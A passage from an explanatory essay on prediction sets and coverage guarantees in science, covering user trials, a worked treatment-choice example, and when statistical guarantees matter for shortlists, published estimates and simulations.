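| Name the object in a photograph (20 options) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment (10 options) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Classify a name in a sentence (10 options) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate when shown conformal sets than when shown the top three answers, although the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. Getting a set did not always make people faster than having no help.

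The trial is good evidence that sets of varying size help people. It provides little evidence about the value of a theorem, because both groups saw a roughly accurate coverage figure. The benefit must have come from the smaller sets or from larger sets signaling more doubt, and sets without a theorem could have the same advantages.

The experiment from Hullman's laboratory leaves the same gap, because the sets its participants saw kept their stated coverage even on unfamiliar images. Across all the altered images her team generated, coverage of the 95 per cent sets fell to somewhat above 80 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the top ten answers and 43 per cent for the top one. Critics worry most about cases where the stated coverage is badly wrong, and the researchers would have had to pick images very selectively to create one.

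Hullman suspects that a set with a misleading guarantee could still be useful if it makes people consider more possibilities. This is a claim about discovery in Duede's sense. She finds it hard to say exactly how this would work, and neither experiment tests it. She also suggests showing sets selectively, for example by withholding sets with a single label, which people may trust too much.

Decisions can also improve when they account for outcomes outside the prediction set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best cautious policy for a given set. This policy weighs the worst loss inside the set against a penalty for losses outside it. Suppose a doctor knows only a 90 per cent prediction set. Treatment A has a worst loss of 2 inside the set and 100 outside it, and treatment B has 4 inside and 5 outside. A doctor who considers only the losses inside the set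 would choose A. But if the truth lies outside the set 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss could reach 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 for A, and only 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1 for B. In tests that included medical diagnosis, a method built on this idea made fewer critical mistakes than competing methods, especially when losses outside the set were large.

Here the guarantee matters because its 10 per cent miss rate enters the calculation. If the true miss rate for this kind of patient were 1 per cent, A would have an expected loss of at most 3.0 and B at most 4.0, so the choice would reverse. The doctor therefore needs coverage that holds for similar patients, which marginal coverage does not provide.

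### A shortlist and a published estimate

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different cases in mind. Suppose a model predicts that 90 per cent of the candidates on its shortlist will work, but the true figure is 60 per cent. After 20 tests the laboratory has about 12 successes. If the prediction were correct, 12 or fewer successes would occur only about once in 2,400 such sets of tests, so the laboratory quickly learns that the model is overconfident. It has lost a few weeks and still has 12 good candidates. A formal guarantee would have helped it plan its budget, but the conclusion that these 12 work rests on the tests.

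A published population estimate gets no such correction. In the first section's example, a model with 91 per cent accuracy puts the share of residues with some feature at 27 per cent when the truth is 20. If a second team runs the same model on a million other residues, it will also get 27 per cent, and the repeated error will look like a successful replication. Two hundred gold-standard labels for randomly chosen residues would reveal the error more than nine times in ten, and prediction-powered inference can use such labels to correct the estimate. Collecting them is a small effort compared with the harm done when other researchers build on a wrong figure.

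How strict a test should be also depends on how much harm a false claim would do. In the earlier example of a search through 1,000 datasets, telling Claude Opus 5.5 to apply a 5 per cent standard loses 29 real findings but avoids 279 false ones, so the stricter test is better whenever a false finding does more than about a tenth as much harm as a real one does good. A laboratory that can check a finding in an afternoon may prefer the looser test. A false finding published in a journal can do far more harm to other groups. Cornelio and colleagues mention the claim that some bacteria could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, which led to years of wasted work before other researchers refuted it.

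The assumptions behind a guarantee are also easier to meet in some cases than in others. A biologist estimating what share of residues have some property can choose the residues to label at random, which makes the main assumption true by design, as randomizing a treatment does. A materials scientist who calibrates on old crystals and screens new ones has to assume the two are alike, and in the CrystalJev tests such calibration often failed until the researchers labelled a random sample of the new crystals. The assumptions are therefore often doubtful for shortlists, but the shortlisted candidates will be tested anyway. Scientists can often make the assumptions hold for population estimates, which usually get no later test.

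Some conclusions can be neither settled by a later test nor proved. Cosmologists, for example, have no other way to measure the density of matter in the universe conclusively, and they cannot prove that their simulator is right. Coverage theorems and coverage tests would apply only to the simulated universe. In such cases, the most useful of Trivedi and Nord's suggestions is to change the simulator in ways that physicists consider plausible and report how far the answer moves. This gives no error rate, but it shows readers which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Independent measurements with different instruments and simulators can provide the nearest equivalent to a later test.
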